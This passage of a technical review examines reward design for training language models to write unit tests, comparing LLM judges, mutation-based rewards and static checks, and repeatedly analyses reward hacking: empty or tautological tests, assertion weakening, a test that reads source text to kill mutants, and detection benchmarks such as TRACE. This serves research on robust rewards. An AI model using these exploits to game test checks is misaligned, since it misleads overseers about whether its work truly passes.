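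Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 79.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 77.3%. Both had done better at judging programs and repairs, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that tests are harder to judge because they give the judge less information. Prometheus-14B, Skywork-Critic-70B and Self-Taught-70B, which were trained specifically as judges, all scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. The models that did well reason at length before answering, as one would expect, since checking an expected value requires solving the problem for that input.

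These models are from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved. A flaw in the design could also inflate the judges' scores. The two tests in a pair have different inputs, and the model that wrote the tests presumably made more mistakes on hard inputs, so a judge could beat 50% by choosing whichever input looks simpler.

Even a good judge is of limited use if the trainer has a correct reference solution, because running that solution always gives the right answer. The judge is more useful when there is no reference solution or when the only available code may contain bugs. But an error rate of one in five also matters more in those cases, because nothing else in the reward would correct the judge's mistakes.

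Jiang and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy depended on which model had written the answers. They suspect that style and formatting influence the verdicts. The style of a model trained to write tests can change a lot during training, so the judge's accuracy measured at the start may not last.

### Spotting weakened assertions

Recognising a trivial assertion should be easier than working out an expected value. The closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, a paper from the AI evaluation company Patronus AI that introduces a benchmark called TRACE. The benchmark contains 517 transcripts of a coding assistant at work, averaging about 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them for realism and labelled any reward hacks. The assistant works honestly in 249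 transcripts and commits at least one of 54 kinds of hack in the other 268. One kind, *assertion weakening*, replaces a check such as `assert f(x) == y` with `assert True`. Others delete a failing test or wrap it in code that hides its failures.

In the first set-up, a model reads one transcript at a time and decides whether it contains a hack. GPT-5.2 had the highest detection rate, at 45%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 37%. This "detection rate" is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts, rather than the share of hacks caught. On TRACE's mix of the two, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A detector that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 followed this pattern, raising no false alarms but missing most hacks.

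The second set-up puts five or ten transcripts in one prompt and asks which stand out as hacks. GPT-5.2 rose to 63% in this set-up, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points when it saw ten transcripts. This suits GRPO, because a trainer could show the judge the whole group of outputs. TRACE's groups mix unrelated tasks, so tests of the same function might be easier to compare. However, models identified the type of hack more accurately as the share of honest transcripts rose from 25% to 90%. If the same holds for tests, a judge that sees whole groups would be least reliable once most of the group is degenerate.

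TRACE doesn't give a separate figure for assertion weakening. The models did fairly well at naming the type of hack when the assistant had tampered with tests, but much worse when the hack depended on intent, such as padding code with comments to make it look better. However, an LLM with instructions to be generous decided whether each name matched.

The researchers also read some of the models' reasoning. When models caught a hack, they quoted the offending code and worked out its consequences. One wrote that a test "will ALWAYS pass because it's comparing identical values", which is also the flaw in test C. Models often missed a hack when the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or when the assistant had admitted the shortcut. A confident comment in a generated test might mislead a judge in the same way.

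It is hard to say how these results carry over to judging new unit tests. A single test is much shorter than a 26-message transcript, which should make it easier to judge. But when an assistant weakens an existing assertion, the judge can compare it with the stronger version in the transcript, and it has no such version to compare with when a policy writes B from scratch.

### The missing comparison, and one use in training

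RM-RF, CodeJudgeBench and TRACE all measured accuracy on fixed samples, with no policy being trained to raise the judge's scores. Even for fixed samples, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an LLM rate a large set of generated tests and then checked whether the highly rated tests kill more mutants or find more real faults. Masud and colleagues recommend a similar check for any learned reward on software tasks. They say designers should report how well the learned reward's ranking agrees with that of a more trustworthy signal, where both are available.

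Slightly more evidence exists on how well LLM judges agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes a judge of test documents, test scripts and test reports whose scores correlated highly with those of human experts. The review also mentions a study of bug reports in which human reviewers became less accurate as they tired, while the LLM stayed consistent. But human ratings are a doubtful standard for assertions, judging by the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), and a judge that agreed perfectly with such programmers would repeat their mistakes.

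At least one system has used LLM ratings to train a model that writes tests. In *MONA* (2025), a study of multi-step reward hacking, a model first writes tests for a short Python problem and then writes code to pass them. An LLM judge rates the tests, and the reward for the code is mainly the share of those tests it passes. This creates an incentive to write easy tests, which is the behaviour the study set out to prevent. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems to improve with training.

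In the worked example in the judge's prompt, a test case with the right expected value scores 1, one with a wrong value scores 0.3, and the suite gets the average, 0.65. This score discourages wrong expected values, but it doesn't reward a suite for catching more faults. If the judge made no mistakes, D and E would both score 1. Adding the check at 50 to D can't raise its score, and would lower it if the judge wrongly calculated a delivery charge for an order of exactly 50.

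## The case for correcting the execution reward instead

Test A passes on the correct `shipping` function and on all five of its mutants, so its result doesn't help distinguish a correct program from a faulty one. The argument for changing the execution reward is that any reward that credits such a test is measuring the wrong thing. Adding an assertion check or a judge leaves that reward in place and gives the policy another score to satisfy. It would be better to reward a test only if it separates correct programs from faulty ones and no earlier test in the suite has already done so.

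One advantage of rewarding tests for catching faults is that nobody has to list the tricks. A static checker needs a different rule for each of A, B and C, and a judge has to detect each one. With a fault-catching reward, all three get no reward because no mutant makes them fail. This reward also gives the policy an incentive to move from D to E, which RLSQM's checks and MONA's judge do not.

Running every test on every faulty program takes a lot of compute, but the amount is manageable for small functions. Huang and colleagues prepared their faulty programs (mutants) in advance and reused them throughout training, which cut the time to score a test suite from about 110 seconds to about one second. Running tests still took around 60% of their training time.

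Researchers have trained test-writing models on at least four rewards of this kind. The rewards differ mainly in where the faulty programs come from and how they divide credit among the tests in a suite.

### MIST-RL: paying only for new mutants

In MIST-RL, the policy writes a suite one test at a time, and the trainer keeps a list of the mutants that the suite has killed so far. Zhu and colleagues score each new test as follows:

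- a test that fails on the correct program loses points;
- a test that passes but kills no new mutant loses 0.5 × e^(t/10) points, where t is its position in the suite;
- a test that kills new mutants earns 3 times their combined value, plus 0.05 times the static score for assertion quality.

The penalty for a redundant test grows from about 0.55 points for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth. The static score has such a small weight that it can do little more than break ties. (The paper isn't consistent about the constants. An appendix gives 1 instead of 3 for the mutants, and the loss for a failing test is 1 point in one place and 10 in another.)

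Here is how a suite for `shipping` would score if each mutant were worth 1, leaving out the static score.

*Constructed for illustration: MIST-RL's reward for four tests of `shipping`, written in this order.*

| Test asserts | Mutants it kills | New mutants | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for 10 | `<`; 5 to 6 | 2 | +6 |
| 0 for 60 | `<`; 0 to 1 | 1 | +3 |
| 0 for 50 | `>`; `<`; 50 to 51; 0 to 1 | 2 | +6 |
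| 0 for 70 | `<`; 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

Under a plain mutation score, the test for 70 would not reduce the policy's reward. Here it does, even though the test is sound, because the test for 60 already catches every mutant that the test for 70 can catch.

Zhu and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B further. On HumanEval+, this raised the share of mutants killed from 45.53% to 74.03%, while the average suite shrank from 7.61 tests to 6.14. The share also rose from 61.08% to 70.27% on MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, and from 49.08% to 57.90% on the data-science problems of DS-1000.

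About 20 points of this 28.5-point gain don't depend on rewarding tests only for killing mutants that earlier tests missed. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that ignored which mutants earlier tests had killed, and it still reached 65.1% on HumanEval+. The incremental reward added about 9 points more.

The gain was also much smaller than the large improvement on mutants when they used the tests to pick the best of ten programs, which is a task people might use the tests for. Their tests picked a correct program for 80 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems (48.78%), and CodeRM-8B's tests did so for 75. With 20 programs to choose from, the lead was two problems.

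MIST-RL can still give the highest reward to an empty test when the function is hard. Test A loses about half a point as the only test in a suite, while a single test with a wrong expected value loses at least one point. If every other suite in the group asserts wrong values, A has the highest reward, and GRPO makes it more likely. This follows from the formula, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

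### UTRL: catching a rival model's mistakes

Mutants are artificial, and a fixed set of them doesn't get harder as the test writer improves. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* takes its faulty programs from a second model instead. Its method, UTRL, trains one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write tests and another copy to write programs.

The test writer reads a programming problem, without seeing a solution, and writes a set of test cases, each with an input and an expected output. The trainer runs them on a known correct solution and discards any that it fails. It then runs the rest on eight programs from the code writer. The *discrimination reward* is the share of those programs that fail at least one remaining test case, so if four out of six programs fail, for example, the reward is 0.67. The full reward is

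0.85 × discrimination + 0.15 × validity,

where validity is the number of correct test cases divided by the number written, or by 12 if the model wrote fewer than 12.

The code writer then trains to pass the tests, and the test writer trains again on the code writer's improved programs. After the code writer trained, the discrimination reward fell from 0.626 to 0.375, because the remaining mistakes were harder to catch. More training of the test writer raised it to 0.447, and a third round added little.

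For each of 945 competition problems, the researchers used the tests to choose one of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. With tests from Qwen3-4B, the chosen program was correct 9.8% of the time before UTRL training and 14.9% after. The figure was 13.3% with GPT-4.1's tests and 20.3% with the benchmark's own tests, which number about 200 per problem.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from rewarding the tests for catching faults. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the test writer for 50 steps with different reward weights. The full reward led to 13.8% correct choices, compared with 13.1% for validity alone, which gives no credit for catching faults. Discrimination alone led to 11.5%, and about half of its test cases were wrong. At least early in training, learning to write a dozen correct test cases accounted for most of the gain. The discrimination reward may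 matter more in longer runs, once the code writer's mistakes become harder to find.

The researchers also tried the validity score without the minimum of 12, and the model ended up writing only two or three trivial test cases, mostly copies of the examples in the problem statement. This happened because, without the minimum, two correct test cases earn the full 0.15 for validity, and adding a harder one could lower the ratio. With the minimum, the same two earn 0.025. So a reward for catching faults doesn't rule out trivial tests if another part of the reward gives them full marks, even when that part has a small weight.

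### A reward for information about correctness

In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) train one model to write both programs and tests. They reward a test for how much its results reduce uncertainty about which programs are correct.

For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 32 tests. The problem comes with trusted tests, and y is the share of them that a program passes. The trainer also records whether each program passes the generated test, which we can call e. The reward for the generated test is

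I(e; y) if e and y have a positive covariance, and 0 otherwise,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(e; y) = Σ P(e, y) × log [ P(e, y) ÷ (P(e) × P(y)) ].

The probabilities are shares of the 16 programs, and the sum runs over every combination of e and y that occurs.

Test A gets zero reward because every program passes it. If every program passes a test, then P(pass) = 1 and P(pass, y) = P(y). Each fraction inside the logarithm therefore equals 1, so each logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. The same holds for a test that every program fails.

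The covariance condition is there because mutual information ignores direction. If a test expects a wrong value, correct programs might fail it and some bad ones might pass. Its results would then carry a lot of information about correctness, but in reverse, so the condition sets its reward to zero. This avoids the problem MIST-RL has on hard functions. An empty test earns zero and a wrong one can't earn less, so the reward never favours the empty test.

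Nunez and Najafirad give an example in which the program must count the sequences of N positive integers whose product is M. Eight of the 16 programs are correct. One test uses N = 3 and M = 12, for which the answer is 18. All eight correct programs and one incorrect program pass, and the test gets a reward of 0.685. Another test uses N = 1 and M = 1, for which the answer is 1. All 16 programs pass, so the test gets a reward of zero even though its expected value is correct.

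The figure of 0.685 also points to a weakness. A perfect test, which all the correct programs pass and all the incorrect ones fail, would earn 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so letting one bad program through barely lowers the reward. This is because y can take many values and there are only 16 programs. If all 16 had different values of y, knowing y would identify the program and therefore its test result. Any test that eight programs passed and eight failed would then earn the full 0.693, provided the covariance was positive, even if it let several bad programs through and rejected several good ones. The estimate probably needs a correction for small samples, although Nunez and Najafirad say it doesn't.

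They deal with redundancy separately. If two tests pass and fail exactly the same programs, the trainer tries to keep only one. In one case, two tests of a Fibonacci-like sequence checked different terms but rejected the same two programs, so the trainer dropped one. The policy isn't penalised for a dropped test but doesn't learn from it either.

The main results are for writing programs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model, solved an average of 30.18% of problems across five benchmarks on the first attempt, and training raised this to 35.94%. A version that rewarded tests for being easy to pass reached 33.91%. A version that didn't write tests at all reached 33.51%, so training on easy tests was hardly better than no test training. Two full runs with the information reward differed by 0.61 points, which makes the two-point advantage over the easy-test reward unlikely to be pure noise.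 (The paper defines the easy-test reward in two different ways, but test A would earn the maximum under both.)

There is less evidence about the tests themselves. On new problems, programs that passed all 16 generated tests were correct 86.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for those that passed three or fewer. This is a useful signal, but the paper gives no comparable figures for tests from the untrained model or the other versions. One incorrect program mixed up two lists after copying one to the other, but it passed all 16 generated tests because none of them copied a list, changed one copy and then read the other.

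### Ockhamareto: scoring the whole suite

Huang and colleagues also use mutants, but their policy writes a whole suite at once. It writes eight suites for each function, and the trainer starts from each suite's quality score (0.2 for passing on the reference code, 0.8 for the mutation score). They left coverage out of the score because of their argument about `is not None` assertions, but they didn't train a version that included coverage, so they have no measured result to support the choice.

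Training on the quality score alone helped little. On ULT, a benchmark of Python functions from public repositories, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's mutation score from 14.5% to 18.9%. On the other four benchmarks, the trained model scored about the same as the untrained one or slightly worse. So replacing coverage with mutants may not be enough if the policy gets one number for a dozen tests, with no information about which tests raised it.

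Ockhamareto adds credit for individual tests. A passing test's score is the share of all mutants that it was the first to kill, and a failing test gets a penalty. The trainer subtracts the suite's average from each test's score, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the advantage of the tokens in that test. For example, if a suite's three passing tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, and the average is 0.14. The trainer adds 0.13 to the advantage of the first test's tokens and subtracts 0.06 and 0.07 for the other two. Because of a mismatch in how the text splits into tokens, the per-test credit worked for only 68% of suites, and the rest trained without it.

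The other addition is a bonus for small suites. One suite *dominates* another if its quality is at least as high and it has no more tests, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. Any suite that no other suite in the group dominates gets

0.15 + 0.15 × rank,

where rank goes from 0 to 1 and favours suites with fewer tests.

The table compares the result with MIST-RL, which Huang and colleagues reimplemented on the same base model and training data. CodeContests replaces mutants with wrong programs that people submitted to competitions, and TestGenEval-Lite uses code from real projects such as Django.

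*Results for the first five tests of each suite, MIST-RL → Ockhamareto.*

| Benchmark | Mutants or faulty programs caught | Tests counted | Tests that pass on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 31.3% → 49.9% | 4.67 → 2.60 | 72.7% → 68.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 74.5% → 81.6% | 4.94 → 3.10 | 96.7% → 94.5% |
| MBPP+ | 64.0% → 67.8% | 4.89 → 3.12 | 93.1% → 93.7% |
| CodeContests | 32.4% → 44.6% | 4.90 → 3.04 | 64.1% → 61.5% |
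| TestGenEval-Lite | 18.4% → 23.1% | 5.00 → 3.33 | 85.0% → 57.6% |

Ockhamareto caught more faults with fewer tests on every benchmark. The comparison may be a little unfair to MIST-RL, whose suites had a dozen or more tests here, about twice as many as Zhu and colleagues reported. Its redundancy penalty may therefore not have worked as intended, and counting only five tests discards most of each suite. But Ockhamareto was still well ahead in a separate study of 100 functions that varied the number of tests allowed.

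Removing the per-test credit lowered the mutation score on ULT from 49.9% to 41.2%, and removing the size bonus lowered it to 40.0%. Either addition alone therefore more than doubled the 18.9% achieved with the plain quality score. Huang and colleagues don't fully explain why rewarding shorter suites helps so much. One possibility is that a shorter suite is less likely to contain an error that stops it from running and gives it a score of zero.

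The main drawback is correctness. Ockhamareto's tests passed on the reference code less often than MIST-RL's on four of the five benchmarks, and on TestGenEval-Lite more than two in five did not pass. The per-test credit seems partly responsible, because 68.8% of the tests on ULT passed with it and 77.1% passed without it. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The trained model with 27 billion parameters killed 61.0% of mutants on ULT, but only 60.1% of its tests passed. A developer would have to work out whether each failing test had found a bug or expected the wrong value.

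### Can an empty test win the size bonus?

Huang and colleagues write that a suite that gives up quality to be smaller "earns nothing" from the bonus, because a larger and better suite dominates it. But under their definition, a suite can dominate another only if it has no more tests than the other, so a larger suite never dominates a smaller one, however good it is. Elsewhere they acknowledge that suites with different trade-offs all remain eligible.

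Suppose one suite in the group consists of test A, and another has four passing tests that kill 10% of the mutants.

*Constructed for illustration: two suites under Ockhamareto's default weights.*

| Suite | Quality | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passing test, kills nothing | 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Four passing tests, kill 10% | 0.28 | 0.15 + 0 | 0.43 |

The empty suite scores higher than the suite of four tests, assuming that these two are the only suites in the group to get the bonus and so have the highest and lowest ranks. The four tests would have to kill more than 18.75% of the mutants to overtake the empty suite, and the untrained model averaged 14.5% on ULT. The per-test credit doesn't help, because a suite's only test always has the suite's average credit.

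The result also depends on no other one-test suite in the group passing and killing a mutant. Such a suite would have higher quality at the same size, so it would dominate the empty one, which would lose its whole bonus and drop to 0.20.

On ULT, the trained model wrote an average of 3.02 tests per function rather than empty suites, and the first test alone killed 33.3% of the mutants. Huang and colleagues also trained a version with both bonus weights doubled, which raises the break-even point to 37.5%. Its suites were smaller, averaging 2.31 tests, and its mutation score fell to 47.2%. These changes are in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but they are far from a collapse.

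A plausible reason is that the untrained model usually wrote a dozen or more tests, so one-test suites were probably rare at the start. If the policy had begun to write them more often, some would have killed mutants, and the empty ones would have lost their bonus. The incentive should weaken as the policy starts to follow it. But it would persist on functions so hard that no single test in the group kills a mutant, and empty suites on those functions might not show up in an average over the whole benchmark. UTRL collapsed without its 12-test minimum, which suggests that rewards favouring a few safe tests do carry this risk.

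The arithmetic also weakens one of the arguments for the bonus. Huang and colleagues prefer it to a fixed penalty per test because it doesn't set an exchange rate between tests and faults. But the rank term can be worth up to 18.75 percentage points of mutation score, which is in effect an exchange rate. In their study of 100 functions, the number of tests beyond which more weren't worthwhile ranged from one to 14, with a median of three, and neither the function's length nor its complexity predicted it. A strong preference for small suites could do the most harm on functions that need ten tests or more.

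### What a corrected reward still misses

None of these rewards measures whether a developer can read the tests. A shorter suite takes less time to read, but the size bonus counts test functions, not assertions. Test E makes three assertions in one function. Three clearly named tests with one assertion each would kill the same mutants, but Test E would dominate them, and they would earn 1.0 instead of 1.3. The bonus thus rewards packing many checks into one test, a pattern that smell detectors flag. Packing also carries some risk, because a single wrong assertion makes the whole test fail and lose all its kills. Huang and colleagues don't report how many assertions their model put in each test.

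Test F, which checks only that the source text hasn't changed, is a bigger problem. If F can read the mutated source, MIST-RL would give it the full reward as the first test and then penalise every genuine test after it, since no new mutants would be left to kill. Ockhamareto's bonus can widen the reward gap in F's favour. If the equivalent mutant `total > 49` is added to the five mutants of `shipping`, F kills all six and E kills five, giving them quality scores of 1.0 and about 0.87. Both are single tests, so F dominates E and gets the full bonus, which widens the gap from 0.13 to 0.43. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report checking whether their trained models wrote tests like F.

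F is impossible in UTRL and in Nunez and Najafirad's system because their tests contain only inputs and expected outputs, with no code that could open a source file. That format suits competition problems, but it is much less suitable for testing a method that changes an object's state, calls a database or should raise a particular error.

The bug-recording problem depends on what the trainer treats as correct behaviour. MIST-RL and Ockhamareto both use the reference code's behaviour, so on the shop's buggy version they would still reward the assertion that `shipping(50)` is 5 and penalise the correct one. UTRL's test writer is given only the problem statement, so it can't copy a bug from the code, and UTRL's known solutions come from a dataset of competition problems. Nunez and Najafirad use trusted tests. Both rewards are safer as long as those solutions and tests are right, but ordinary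 functions in a repository rarely come with either.

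## Do static checks pick out useful tests, and can worthless tests pass them?

Static checks need neither a reference solution nor trusted tests, so a trainer can apply them to any function in any repository. But they examine only the test's source code, and the trainer wants tests that catch faults. Their value as a reward therefore depends on whether tests that pass the checks catch more faults, and whether they still do once a model is rewarded for passing.

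### Assertions, smells and missed faults

*Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Zhang and Mesbah, 2015) is the best-known argument for looking at assertions. The correlation is plausible because a test without assertions can catch little more than a crash. But the paper concerns the number of assertions in a whole suite, while RLSQM checks whether a single test has at least one. The paper also predates tests written by language models. People usually add an assertion to check something, so more assertions tend to mean more checking, but a model rewarded for assertions may add them just to earn the reward.

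Most of the evidence on test smells doesn't address whether smelly tests miss faults. RLSQM was motivated by two findings, one by Bavota and colleagues about maintenance and one by Spadini and colleagues that smells correlate with production defects. That correlation doesn't show that smelly tests let those defects through. Silva and colleagues ranked smells by how critical they are, using developers' opinions and effects on maintenance, neither of which measures how many bugs a smelly test misses. Citing Panichella and colleagues, they describe smells as signs of possible quality problems that don't necessarily indicate functional failures.

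Panichella and colleagues also raised doubts in 2020 and 2022 about how well smell detectors work on generated tests. A comparison in the RLSQM paper shows one way a detector can mislead. Siddiq and colleagues had found exception handling in 20.7% of the tests that Codex wrote for a set of Java projects, while Steenhoek and colleagues found exception handling or conditional logic in only 2.56% of tests in C#. They attribute the difference to the languages, because Java code that ignores certain exceptions doesn't compile, and catching them inside the test is an easy fix. Applying RLSQM's penalty to Java would therefore penalise many tests for handling exceptions that the language doesn't let them ignore.

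A detector can also miss a serious fault that shows only when the test runs. Testers call a test "rotten green" if it passes even though one of its assertions never ran, like the student-project test whose only assertion was in a `catch` block. According to Silva and colleagues, tools typically find rotten green tests by monitoring execution, which a static check can't do.

### How well coverage and mutation score predict real bugs

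Coverage and mutation score are also stand-ins for catching real bugs, so we should ask whether they pick out useful tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines this for suites written by language models. The study used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects with a buggy and a corrected version of each program. It tested eleven models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 13 settings in total. In each setting, the model wrote one suite for each version of each method, which produced 101,123 tests across all settings. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

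The researchers calculated the correlation with bug detection in three ways. To compare models, they averaged the results for each setting and correlated the 13 averages. For the pooled figure, they repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, each with a suite from one of the models, and correlated the averages of the draws. For the within-model figure, they did the same using only one model's suites.

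*Correlation (Pearson's r) with the share of real bugs detected, for suites written from the corrected code.*

| Measure | Between models | Pooled | Within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.39 | Weak, typically below 0.2 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.37 | Weak, typically below 0.2 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.48 | Weak, below 0.4 |
| Number of tests | About 0.4, not statistically significant | Weak, below 0.4 | Weak, below 0.4 |

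Models whose suites kill more mutants or reach more branches therefore tend to catch more real bugs. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 13 points. A standard calculation puts the true value behind the 0.86 anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96. Suite size doesn't explain the result, because the correlations were still 0.86 for branch coverage and 0.83 for mutation score when Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to ten tests.

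The last column is closest to training, since GRPO compares outputs from a single policy, and the correlations in that column are weak. However, each model wrote only one suite per method from the corrected code, so the within-model figures compare suites for different methods. One method may have mutants that are easy to kill and a bug that is hard to find, while another has the reverse. Such differences weaken the correlation, but they can't affect a GRPO group, where every suite tests the same method. The figures are a reason to be careful about using mutation score as a reward, but they don't measure how well it ranks eight suites for one function.

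The number of tests is the only property in the table that a static check could measure, and its pooled correlation with mutation score was only 0.03. Inozemtseva and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation between suite size and mutation score for human-written tests. Zhao and colleagues think the difference comes from how the suites were built. The earlier researchers drew tests at random from a whole project's pool, so a bigger suite automatically covered more behaviour, while a model writes more tests when a method seems to need them. Whatever the cause, the strong result for human-written suites did not carry over to generated ones, and the same could happen with Zhang and Mesbah's result for assertions.

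Zhao and colleagues didn't check their tests for assertions or smells, but they released the tests with the bug-detection results, so someone could run an analyser like RLSQM's on all of them and fill in the missing rows of the table. For now, there is moderate evidence that coverage and mutation score identify useful generated tests, and hardly any that static checks do.

All of this assumes that the model saw correct code. When the models wrote suites from the buggy version, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in all three comparisons. One bug was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should have ignored which Java type stored them, but it treated the same letters in different types as unequal. A model asserted that the two texts were equal when it saw the corrected code, and unequal when it saw the buggy code. The assertions differ only in `assertTrue`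 and `assertFalse`, so RLSQM's checks score both the same. Mutation testing can't credit the correct assertion because it fails on the buggy code.

### Running the checks on the shipping tests

Steenhoek and colleagues concentrated on four properties when they combined rewards: the test contains an assertion, calls the focal method, doesn't repeat an assertion on consecutive lines, and has no conditional logic or exception handling. A test gets one point for each property the reward includes, or −1 if it doesn't parse.

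The table applies those rules to the six tests of `shipping` and to a test with an empty body. It shows three versions of the reward that Steenhoek and colleagues used in training. The scores follow from the rules and don't come from a training run.

*Constructed for illustration: RLSQM's combined rewards for seven tests of `shipping`.*

| Test | All four properties (maximum 4) | Focal call and no conditionals or exceptions (maximum 2) | Absence of the two smells (maximum 2) | Mutants killed |
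|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty body | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 of 5 |
| A: calls only | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 5 |
| B: results are not `None` | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 5 |
| C: results equal themselves | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 5 |
| D: two correct fees | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| E: three correct fees | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 of 5 |
| F: source text unchanged | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 of 5, by reading the source |

Even with all four properties in the reward, B, C and F earn the same maximum as D and E. If a GRPO group contained only those five tests, every advantage would be zero, so the checks can't move a policy from B to D. They do exclude A and the empty test, which helps when a model often leaves out assertions, as Codex did.

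The middle reward produced the best RLSQM model, and it gives the maximum to A, which asserts nothing. The last reward gives the maximum even to the empty test, which has no duplicate assertions or conditional logic because it is empty. Any reward for the absence of a fault has this weakness unless another part of the reward requires the test to have content.

More rules would catch more of these tests, but the rules are easy to get around. Suppose a test calls `shipping(60)` and then returns, and the line after the `return` asserts that the fee is 0. The test gets 4 points because it has an assertion, a focal call and neither smell, even though the assertion never runs. A trainer could add a rule against code after a `return`, but the policy could then put the assertion in a helper function that nothing calls.

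The checks can also mark down a good test. E could be written as a loop over three pairs of order totals and expected fees, which many programmers would find neater, and it would still kill all five mutants. But it would lose a point and score below C, because the usual definition of Conditional Test Logic includes loops. A good test can also lose points if its assertion is in a shared helper and the analyser looks for assertions only in the test itself. Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that even a test without assertions can be useful. For example, if the bug in `shipping` were a crash on large orders, A could catch it with the right input.

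### What happened in RLSQM's training

Models have written empty tests in practice. In RLSQM's unstable runs on base Codex, which hadn't been fine-tuned first, the model wrote repeated assertions, repeated comments or empty tests. Steenhoek and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In *mode collapse*, the model writes only a narrow range of tests, such as empty test methods. In *catastrophic forgetting*, it neglects every property except the one being rewarded.

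They don't say which reward led to which failure, but their scoring rule gives one possible reason for the empty tests. About 83% of base Codex's tests parsed. If the reward covers only the two smells, a test that has neither of them and parses 83% of the time earns about

0.83 × 2 − 0.17 × 1 = 1.49

points on average. An empty test is almost certain to parse, so it earns 2. The policy can gain half a point by writing nothing, without any change in the smells themselves. A reward for assertions doesn't have this problem, because an empty test earns 0 from it and an ordinary Codex test earns more than that on average.

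The repetition probably has a different cause. RLSQM gives no extra points for a second assertion, so repeating one didn't raise the reward. Base Codex already repeated assertions and comments until it ran out of space, which left the test unfinished and impossible to parse. The researchers had to discourage repetition with a sampling setting when they generated their data. Reinforcement learning may have amplified the repetition without rewarding it, which would make this a training failure but not reward hacking.

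Steenhoek and colleagues used several remedies together:

- They first fine-tuned the model on tests that the analyser had approved, and started reinforcement learning from there.
- They kept some projects out of training and had the policy write tests for them, so that they could choose the saved version of the model (the checkpoint) with the best overall quality. The measure was the sum of the rates of good practices minus the rates of smells.
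- They balanced the reward model's training data, because a few kinds of test made up most of Codex's output and the reward model had become biased.

These remedies worked on the properties the researchers measured. The trained models avoided the repeated assertions and comments. The run that rewarded only the absence of the two smells is the most informative, because an empty test would earn the maximum reward. The model didn't collapse into writing empty tests. On methods from projects held out of training, 93.1% of its tests contained an assertion and 87.9% called the focal method, compared with about 73% on each measure for base Codex.

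One likely reason is that the model had little incentive left to write empty tests by the time reinforcement learning began. After fine-tuning, it wrote few smelly tests and made fewer syntax errors, so most of its tests already earned close to the maximum reward, and an empty test could add very little. The drift penalty was mild but may have outweighed that small gain. Checkpoint selection also protected against empty tests, because a model that wrote nothing else would score 0 on the researchers' quality measure, while one that always included an assertion and a focal call without either smell would score 2.

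Forgetting was also limited but didn't disappear. A model trained first to avoid conditionals and exceptions, and then to avoid duplicate assertions, called the focal method in 80.2% of its tests. Most two-stage models whose second stage targeted a different property reached 86% or more. In another model, trained first to avoid duplicate assertions and then to include assertions, the second stage seems to have undone the first, because 2.78% of its tests had duplicates, the same rate as base Codex.

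This protection is limited because checkpoint selection used the same properties as the reward. It can detect a collapse into empty tests, which lack an assertion and a focal call, but not a collapse into tests like C. A model that wrote only C would score 2, the same as a model that wrote only E. A drift towards C isn't the most likely outcome, because nothing in RLSQM's reward favours C over E and the fine-tuning examples were probably more like D than like C. But it would be more likely under longer training, or with an execution reward that punishes wrong expected values.

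### Static rewards in training on ordinary code

Static quality rewards have failed in the same way when used to train models that write programs. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. One is Yao and colleagues' study of REAL, a system that rewards code for passing program-analysis checks and functional tests. Its maintainability check looks for type errors. Kadam reports that when Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, the model maximised its score by producing empty code or comments. An empty file has no type errors, just as an empty test has no duplicate assertions. Kadam also cites work by Skopin and Kotelnikov as evidence that rewards based only on an analyser push models towards short or empty code.

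The review gives two further examples of static scores failing, even without training. In one study, output that was effectively empty scored 100% on a maintainability index and had no code smells. In another, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, a static analyser. Some of the problem is therefore in the scores themselves, and training makes a policy more likely to exploit their flaws.

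According to Kadam, the reinforcement-learning methods that avoid this collapse combine the quality score with a reward for correct behaviour. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, by Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), is an encouraging example. They trained three small open-weight models on 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped to write, with the reward

0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality.

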